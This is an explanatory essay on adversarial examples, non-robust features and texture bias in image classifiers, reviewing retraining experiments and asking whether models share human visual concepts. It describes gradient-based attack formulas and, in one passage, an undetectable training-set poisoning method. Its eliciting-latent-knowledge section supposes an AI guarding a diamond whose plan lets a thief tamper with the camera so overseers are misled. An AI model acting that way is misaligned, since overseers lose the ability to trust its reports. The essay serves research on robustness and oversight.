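# Non-robust features and texture bias as evidence that vision models do not share human visual concepts

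## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Their labels for ordinary photographs mostly match the ones people would give, but this doesn't show that networks and people use the same properties and categories to reach them. A person's or model's visual ontology is the set of properties and categories it uses to represent a scene.

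Two cases illustrate the main lines of evidence that vision models do not share human visual concepts. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, and the network ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant.

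Many researchers take such results as signs that vision models divide up the visible world in ways foreign to people. If they do, it may be hard to translate what a model has learned into human terms, which matters to anyone who hopes to check a model by questioning it. But "foreign" can mean several things, and the evidence for the claim is much stronger in some senses than in others.

### Training and features

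A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour at each point. A neural network turns this grid into a score for every category by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). In convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, connections run only between neighbouring units.

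Training adjusts the network's weights using a large collection of labeled photographs. ImageNet, the collection used in both cases above, has 1,000 categories. For each photograph, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process, called gradient descent, over the whole collection many times. Researchers then measure the network's accuracy on photographs outside the training set. Training that aims only for accuracy on ordinary images is called standard training.

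Nothing in standard training prescribes which properties of a photograph the network should use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. One such function might measure how furry an image is. In their simplified classifier, which has only two categories, the program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the category by the sign of the total:

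$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

Any feature that correlates with the label helps lower the loss. A tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over another pattern that predicts the label equally well, even one that a person would not recognize.

Freiesleben's example is a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the outline of the object, which more or less defines the category; pleats and shoelaces, which people also treat as clues; the typical surface of knitwear, which people seldom rely on; or a background or colour that happens to go with sweaters in that one collection of photographs. All but the last would carry over to new photographs, but if they predict the training labels equally well, the training loss is the same whichever the network uses.

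Geirhos and colleagues use "feature" only for what a network computes and "cue" for a property of the object itself, such as its colour or outline. The distinction is useful because a photograph can show a cue that no feature of the network responds to.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed very slightly to make a model misclassify it, while people see no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies mathematically how small the distance between the original and altered images can be.

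The search for an adversarial example runs on the same machinery as training. In training, the photograph stays fixed and the weights move to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues then shift every pixel at once, by the same small amount, in the harmful direction:

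$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make, in this case to any single pixel value. For the panda it was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Each shift is tiny, but they all push the loss in the same direction. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reports that the network's confidence in "gibbon" was 99.3%.

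This method takes a single step, and its inventors designed it for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that finds better adversarial examples by taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and cutting back the change whenever it exceeds the budget. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label by changing the pixels to lower the loss for that label, instead of raising it for the correct one.

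The budget approximates "people see no difference", but not always closely. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by a quarter of the range between blank paper and full ink. A simple classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily.

Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained on a different part of the data. This effect, called transfer, is one reason to doubt that the errors are quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features. These features predict the label on ordinary images, but a perturbation within the allowed size can reverse that relationship.

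### Texture and shape

The change in the picture of a cat with elephant skin is visible. Geirhos and colleagues made the picture using style transfer, a technique that redraws the content of one picture with the surface texture of another. A picture that combines the shape of one category with the texture of another is called a cue-conflict image.

They define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, such as elephant skin, where one patch is much like the next. Scale also matters, because a single bottle is an object with a shape, but a picture crammed with bottles side by side is a texture, even though each bottle keeps its own contours. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. The outer boundary alone is the silhouette. Global shape is the arrangement of the whole object,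 and local shape is the contours within small parts of it. The distinction is useful because a network could respond to the curve of an ear without detecting where the ear is on the animal.

ResNet-50 assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat" when shown the original photograph of the cat, and 81.4% to "Indian elephant" when shown the elephant skin alone. For the combined picture, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", followed by the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan. Those three labels total 99.9%, which leaves about 0.1% for all other labels, including every breed of cat, although a human viewer can plainly see the cat's outline.

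### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that makes the question of shared ontologies practical. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It contains a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan of action, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. The model would have to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so in that sense it would have information its overseers lack. The overseers want to ask whether the diamond is still in the vault and get a truthful answer. It is hard to train a model to answer such questions truthfully, because in every case that people can judge for themselves, a truthful answer is the same as a prediction of what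 a person would conclude.

The problem is easier if the model represents the things people ask about. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the model keeps a record of what is at each position in space, while people think of the diamond as being "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A short procedure can search the positions for the diamond and report which human description fits. They call a program that answers in this way a direct translator. The same might hold for a vision model that infers the positions and velocities of objects in order to predict the next frame of a video, as Gerlach describes in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a notice for a talk by Christiano. If a model made good predictions without representing anything that corresponds to a diamond, nobody would know what to look up. Adversarial examples and texture bias matter to this problem to the extent that they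 show that vision models predict well without representing the things people ask about.

### Three claims

Discussions of the two lines of evidence often run together three claims:

- (a) The model uses evidence that people cannot see.
- (b) The model gives different weight to evidence that people can see.
- (c) The model lacks a category that people use, or has one with no human counterpart.

Only (c) is strictly a difference in ontology, because a model could fit (a) or (b) and still sort animals into the same kinds as people do.

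Buckner illustrates (a) with bird plumage. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in the eye, and a patch of feathers that is vivid to them can look uniformly dark to most people. Suppose a bird recognises its own species by such a patch. A birdwatcher cannot see the patch as the bird does, but shares the category and can check the bird's choices by listening to the songs of the birds it picks out.

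A knitted slipper illustrates (b). It has the outline of a shoe and the surface of a sweater. Most people would put it with the shoes, but someone who sorts laundry by feel might put it with the sweaters. They all can see the knit and the outline, and they know what sweaters and shoes are.

Words without a translation are examples of (c). *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) mentions the Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly the warmth and cosiness of good company. A visitor at the same table may notice the same things but have no single category that covers them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" is a more artificial example. Buckner defines it as green before a certain time or blue after it. Someone who sorted stones into grue and not grue would be looking at the same stones with the same eyes, so (c) can be true where (a) is false.

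Claim (c) may also stop being true. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the stock of human concepts grows. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Those ideas had no human counterpart until the grandmasters learned them.

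A good test of whether an invisible pattern supports (c) is whether people could describe it in familiar terms once an instrument made it visible. If invisibility were enough, any model that used such a pattern would count as having a richer ontology than ours, and (c) would be true almost by definition. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks brought out the shape of a frog. People can describe that shape, so in this case (a) holds and (c) does not. Claim (b) also becomes hard to separate from (c) as the weights become extreme. A network that ignored outlines altogether would apply the label "elephant" to anything with elephant skin. People can describe that category, but it is not what they mean by "elephant".

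Much of the literature passes over these distinctions quickly. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated only that classifiers are sensitive to changes too small to see, but they took this to suggest that classifiers are not learning the "true underlying concepts" behind the labels, a version of (c). Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore "incomprehensible to humans". Brittleness under tiny changes is a reason to think people cannot see the features, but whether people could understand them is a separate question. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) goes from features that people do not attend to straight to doubting whether people will ever understand these models' "concepts". Freiesleben argues that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts, but this argument works only if every predictive pattern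 counts as a concept. His own example of a non-human concept, the typical texture of a sweater, is something anyone can see, and fits (b) better.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the opposing view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. They reply in part that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples. If so, that supports (a) more directly than (c). Their stronger evidence for (c) comes from board games, where both players can see the whole board.

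A wrong label fits all three claims equally well or, in some cases, fits none of them. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) suggests that part of the apparent gap between people and machines may come from how researchers compare them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises an argument by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who separates performance on a task from the underlying competence because people and machines often take a test under different conditions. Researchers have had to do more than count errors to tell the claims apart. One approach is to alter the training photographs so that only the evidence people cannot see predicts the label, and then test what a network can learn from them.

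## Retraining experiments with non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues made several training sets of this kind. A network trained on one of them learned to classify ordinary photographs, even though every image in the set looks mislabeled to a person. The experiments rely on a distinction between robust and non-robust features, which the researchers define for a classifier with two categories.

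### Definitions

Call the two labels $+1$ and $-1$. Ilyas's team first rescale every feature $f$ so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1, because otherwise anyone could make a feature look more predictive by multiplying it by ten. For a positive number $\rho$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature's sign matches the label and negative when it doesn't. A useful feature therefore points to the correct label on average, though it may point to the wrong label for many individual images. If a feature reliably points to the wrong label, its negative is useful.

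A useful feature is also robust if, for some positive number $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains every change $\delta$ that the perturbation budget allows for the image $x$. The symbol $\inf$ means that the attacker picks the most damaging change for each image separately. A robust feature still points to the correct label on average after these changes. A useful, non-robust feature points to the correct label on unaltered images but fails the robustness condition, even with $\gamma$ set to zero.

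The calculation is simple for a feature that is just a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that its average under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

where $a$ is the list of weights and $\epsilon$ the budget. The top of the fraction measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can push the weighted sum, and the bottom measures how much the sum varies across ordinary images. A feature is fragile if it varies little from photograph to photograph compared with how far an attacker can push it. For example, if its usefulness is 0.2 and the attacker can take away 0.5, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature now points to the wrong label. A feature with a usefulness of 0.8 would survive the same attack with 0.3 left.

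Standard training gives robust features no advantage. Adversarial training does, because it replaces the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$ with the loss after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The training program attacks each image using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A network that depended on non-robust features would keep failing on these images, so this training discourages their use.

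Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition "vacuous" because every distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on every image the distribution can produce and can differ from it only on the slightly altered images that an attacker makes. We therefore learn nothing about a particular collection of photographs from the existence of non-robust features in this sense, and all that matters is whether networks learn them.

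Ilyas and colleagues note that the definition doesn't quite match the intuitive idea, because it also covers a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one. Goh constructs such a mixture. An attacker can reverse the mixture by perturbing its useless part, even though all its predictive value comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out this explanation, although their definition does not.

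### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as bird, cat and ship. It has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs by standard training.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target category.
3. Alter the photograph by an attack of 100 small steps aimed at the target category.
4. Label the altered image with the target category.
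5. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The altered image in step 3 is

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x',t)$$

where $t$ is the target and $L_C$ the loss of the first network. The budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker spread it evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each would move by about two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A picture of a bird altered in this way still looks like a bird, but its label might now be "cat".

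Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version they picked a target at random for each photograph. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every category to the next one on the list. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which combines some of ImageNet's categories into nine groups such as dog, bird and insect. The new networks had the following accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

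| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of photographs that other researchers collected later, scoring 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the original test set.

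The CIFAR-10 results are clearer evidence than the Restricted ImageNet figures. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet's nine groups, so a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test set keeps those proportions. Neither altered training set favors that answer, though, since random targets spread the labels evenly and the fixed rule gives every dog another group's label.

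### Why fixed targets are the stricter test

With random targets, what a person sees in an image is initially unrelated to its label, but the perturbation can create a slight correlation. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team's replies to their critics, gives an example with one robust feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that an attacker can move by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's average agreement with the new labels is zero. Pushing each image towards its target raises this to about 0.1. The push is too weak to turn a dog into a cat, but it always goes in the direction of the label, so a new network could learn from it. This leakage from robust features could account for some of the 63.3%.

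Fixed targets prevent this. If every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the same feature starts at −1 and the perturbation brings it only to about −0.9, so it still strongly indicates the wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 version, every training image labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that relied on the visible content would learn to call birds cats, and would then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that often outweighed the visible evidence.

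In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage on CIFAR-10. He took ten provably robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on the altered images using only those features. With random targets, the new classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test photographs right. With fixed targets it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so he found no sign of leakage there. He calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound because a deeper network might extract more from robust features.

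Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of that total than his comparison suggests. Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set.

Two further checks support the fixed-target result. Ilyas and colleagues scored the new network against the shifted labels, which it would give if it had learned from the visible content. It matched those labels on 16.2% of the test photographs, compared with 43.7% for the correct labels. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's classifications, so they should carry little information about the target. A network trained on these images matched the correct labels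 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, so the relabelling procedure alone doesn't produce the effect.

The same control with random targets gave 25.2%, well above guessing and close to Goh's figure, which is what leakage would predict.

The fixed-target set also answers Goh's point about mixtures. If the first network's non-robust features were all mixtures of a robust, useful part and a useless part, the perturbation would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still correlate with the original category, so a new network would learn to link it to the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs.

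### Removing non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite, making a "robustified" training set with as little non-robust evidence as possible. They began with an adversarially trained network and looked at the activity of its last layer before the category scores. For each training photograph $x$, they picked another photograph at random and changed its pixels until the network's activity matched its activity for $x$:

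$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $g$ gives the activity of that layer. The result $x_r$ receives the label of $x$. Because the starting photograph was random, whatever remains of it shouldn't help to predict the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still help to predict it.

They then trained a new network on these images by standard training. As a control, they did the same with images made by matching the activity of a standard network. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

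| Training | Ordinary images | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on ordinary photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the standard way on robustified images resisted nearly half of the weaker attacks, even though its training included no attacked images. Ordinary networks' vulnerability must therefore depend partly on their training photographs. The control images mostly look like the random photographs they started from, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

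But training on the robustified set produces much less robustness than adversarial training. Some of the gap comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images, since the same network resisted 62.5% of weak attacks on new robustified images. A large gap remains, which later researchers have explained in different ways.

### Transfer between networks

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn the same non-robust features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from those images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Their explanation predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 might produce both effects.

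Nakkiran approached the question from the other side by making adversarial examples that don't transfer. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. His attack lowers the sum of two losses:

$$L(f,x',t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x',y)\big]$$

The first term pushes the attacked network, $f$, towards the target $t$, and the second keeps the ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct label $y$. The second term stops the attacker from using any pattern in the target category that all the networks respond to.

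When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the usual method fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's method fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but the newly trained one only 0.8% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A network trained on the usual kind classified 23.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on his kind. The second network scored below chance because it learned from the visible content instead, matching the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. He concludes that some adversarial examples are "bugs", errors in one network that don't reflect any predictive pattern in the photographs. He also shows that label noise and overfitting can cause such errors in an artificial problem with all-black and all-white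 images.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing bugs won't be enough to make networks robust. They add that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between how well perturbations transfer and how much they teach a new network, because his don't transfer and teach it almost nothing. His training set falls close to the line formed by their five network designs.

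Their claim that networks trained on the fixed-target set rely more on the non-robust evidence than on the visible evidence is less secure than the rest of their reply. In their own experiment, the network matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's replication with the usual perturbations, the shifted labels led by 40.4% to 23.7%. When he measured the perturbation budget by total distance instead, the correct labels led by only 33.2% to 27.3%. Networks can learn non-robust features even when the visible evidence points to a different label, but whether they rely more on those features depends on the set-up.

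Nakkiran also points out a practical consequence. If someone perturbs each training photograph towards the next category but keeps its correct label, then by the same logic as before, a network trained on these images will tend to give ordinary photographs the previous category's label, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Based on Ilyas's figures, this would happen 43.7% of the time. A person who checked the training set would find nothing wrong with the pictures or the labels.

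### Copying the first network

Another possible explanation is that the new network learns to copy the first. In a further comment from 2019, Eric Wallace suggested that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. The altered images' new labels match the first network's answers, so a new network trained on enough of these images might learn the first one's decision rule, whatever that rule depends on.

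Engstrom and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network can't be copying the first one's weights. It could be copying the first one's features, but that is their own hypothesis, and copied features would give good results on new photographs only if they were predictive. Nakkiran's training set provides the strongest reply, because its labels match the attacked network's answers just as well, yet a network trained on it doesn't recover that network's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

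Wallace also trained networks on unperturbed images labelled with another network's mistakes, and these networks too learned something that carried over to correctly labelled photographs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this might happen. A fairly accurate network might link green backgrounds with frogs and so call a horse in a field a frog. A new network trained on that mistake would learn the same link, which often gives the right answer for real frogs. Since a green background is easy to see, learning from images that look mislabelled doesn't prove that the useful evidence is invisible. In the fixed-target experiment, the conclusion that it is invisible also depends on the small perturbation budget.

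### Separating bugs from predictive features

To find out how common each kind of adversarial example is, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, first repeated the retraining experiments on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, it fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

They then devised a measure for single images. For each network under attack, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights and averaged their answers. The measure compares the averaged answer $\tilde f$ for the original image with the one for the altered image:

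$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

$JS$, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The denominator is the average distance between the networks' answers for ordinary images of the two categories involved. A ratio of 1 means that the four networks respond as differently to the original and altered images as they would to, say, a real cat and a real dog. A ratio near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affects the four networks, so it exploits a bug in the network under attack.

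The mixture depends on how much an attack may change each pixel value. At a limit of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard ResNet-50 scored below 0.10, although most attacks at that limit failed. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. When the limit is large enough, an attacker using the gradient nearly always finds patterns that other networks also respond to.

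The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to small changes made after the attack. Crawford's team flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial images as they had the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label in 95.1% of cases, while those made by Nakkiran's method kept it in only 3.9% and went back to the correct label in 85.7%.

The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same predictive features. If one network had learned a useful pattern that the other four missed, an attack exploiting that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some network designs and datasets, and that there is probably no sharp line between bugs and features.

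### Other ways of training

All of these experiments use supervised training, in which every image has a category label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are also useful in self-supervised training, which doesn't need labels. They tested contrastive learning, where a network learns to match different versions of the same image; masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use in all three, while robust features remained useful. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and aren't "real" features of the images.

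This result limits what the retraining results mean, but doesn't overturn them. A pattern can help a supervised classifier label new photographs even if it helps no other kind of model. It does count against the idea that non-robust features form an alternative description of the visible world, since such a description would presumably be useful for more than one task.

Li and colleagues also report that networks trained by self-supervision on robust features are still easy to fool, and suggest that robust features alone may not be enough to make a model robust. That could help explain why training on robustified images works less well than adversarial training, but Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on robustified images resisted only 2.0% of attacks at 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.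 Only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10 on the new measure, so most worked through features that other networks trained in the same way had also learned. If robust features were insufficient by themselves, the attacks might instead have been bugs.

Crawford's team trained a network on the first robustified set and used it to make a second. The images in the second set looked much like those made from a standard network, with little visible connection to their labels. The network seems to have learned non-robust features again, from images meant to exclude them. This weakens the original claim that one can filter such features out of a training set. The features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the images themselves.

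### Medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images that includes CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and tissue samples. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and trained new networks from scratch. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight regardless of its number of images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a network trained only on the altered images reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, the figure was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

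Another experiment used adversarial training to test how well networks do with mostly robust features. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, which contains retinal scans. Non-robust features therefore seem to contribute to a standard network's performance, though adversarial training may also affect accuracy in other ways.

The order reversed when the test images were noisy, blurred, compressed or altered in contrast. On PathMNIST the standard network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. On OctMNIST they scored 27.72% and 60.90%. Networks trained only on non-robust features fell close to chance on most tasks, except PneumoniaMNIST. A pattern that predicts the diagnosis in one collection of scans may therefore be lost when image quality changes, even if nobody is attacking the system.

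Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so some of their 59.24% result may come from leakage. A fixed-target version would help to rule this out. They also used 32 by 32 pixel images and artificial changes in quality, and differences between real hospitals might have other effects.

### Ordinary photographs

Non-robust features might also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard network was more accurate overall, at 76.15% against 70.4%. There were 5,002 photographs that only the standard network classified correctly, and 2,140 (4.28%) that only the adversarially trained network did. Zhang's team call these 2,140 photographs "jammed" and argue that non-robust patterns in them mislead the standard network.

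To test this, Zhang's team removed fine detail from the photographs with a filter. The standard network's accuracy on the jammed photographs rose from 0% to 31.8%. On the 5,002 photographs that only this network had classified correctly, a somewhat stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to as little as 23.7%. Fine detail seems to help the standard network with some photographs and hurt it with others. But the detail doesn't act alone. When the team transferred it from jammed photographs to ones that both networks had got right, the standard network gave the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases.

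At least part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that any two networks make some different mistakes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measures how often exactly one of two networks is right, starting with pairs that differ only in their random initial weights, and finds that this happens more often as their training methods diverge. Some of the 2,140 photographs would presumably also appear in a comparison between two standard networks, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that baseline. The standard network also got every jammed photograph wrong to begin with, so any change to the images could only raise its score.

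Other results suggest that many of these photographs are borderline cases. The standard network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only about 52%. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 photographs out of the jammed set and 873 new ones in. The sets also overlapped little between different network designs. Zhang and colleagues take this turnover as evidence that jamming is a general property of how networks respond to images, not a defect of particular photographs. It could equally reflect ordinary uncertainty near the boundary between two categories. The filter experiment suggests that non-robust features mislead networks on ordinary photographs, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they help.

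### Invisible evidence and human categories

The fixed-target experiment is strong evidence for claim (a), that models use evidence people cannot see. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong category every time, yet two independent groups trained networks that classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Neither leakage from robust features nor simple copying can explain this result.

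The 43.7% accuracy measures what a network can learn from perturbations while the visible evidence works against it, not how much an ordinary network depends on non-robust features. The adversarially trained network, which uses mostly robust features, still classified 90.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so robust features are enough for most photographs. Ilyas and colleagues relied on the small perturbation budget and the look of the images to infer what people can see, and did not test it.

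The design cannot support or refute claim (c), that models lack human categories or have others of their own, because its categories come from people. The new network can answer only "bird", "cat" or another of the ten labels, and its answer counts as correct only when it matches the label a person gave. A high score means that the network sorts photographs much as people do, but on different evidence. If it also represented a category with no human counterpart, the test would not detect it because there would be no label for it.

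Test accuracy also can't show whether people could describe the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that while models rely on these features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They mention theoretical models in which every image contains a faint added signal that encodes its label. Such a signal would count as a useful, non-robust feature, and a network trained on it could reach the same accuracy whether the signal was a pattern of stripes or something nobody could describe.

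## Theories of why small perturbations fool networks

A network could use only features that people also use and still be easy to fool with changes that people cannot see. If this happens in practice, adversarial examples are weak evidence that networks' visual concepts differ from people's, so it matters why the changes fool them.

Researchers have proposed several causes. Networks may rely on faint but reliable cues, overfit errors in their training labels, store so many features that the features interfere with one another, or give confident labels to far more images than people would. One network may have several of these problems, so evidence for one theory isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

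### Faint but reliable cues

Ilyas and colleagues supplement their retraining experiments with a mathematical model in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The model has two equally common categories, $+1$ and $-1$. The images in each category form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, centred on $\mu$ for one category and $-\mu$ for the other. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is the same for both, records how widely the images vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

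$$y=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

If the cues in an image vary independently, this rule weights each cue by its mean divided by its variance. A cue that differs only slightly between the categories can therefore get a large weight if it hardly varies within each category.

For example, a classifier might use two cues to tell two categories of animal apart. Cue A, perhaps ear length, has means of $+1$ and $-1$ for the two categories and a spread of 1. Cue B, perhaps fur brightness, has means of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ and a spread of 0.05. The weights are $1/1^2=1$ for A and $0.1/0.05^2=40$ for B, so the classifier computes $A+40B$ and chooses the category by the sign.

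For animals in the $+1$ category, this total has a mean of $1+40\times0.1=5$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+(40\times0.05)^2}=\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The mean is $5/2.24\approx2.24$ standard deviations above zero. The classifier is therefore right about 98.7% of the time, which is the share of the bell curve's area that lies above zero.

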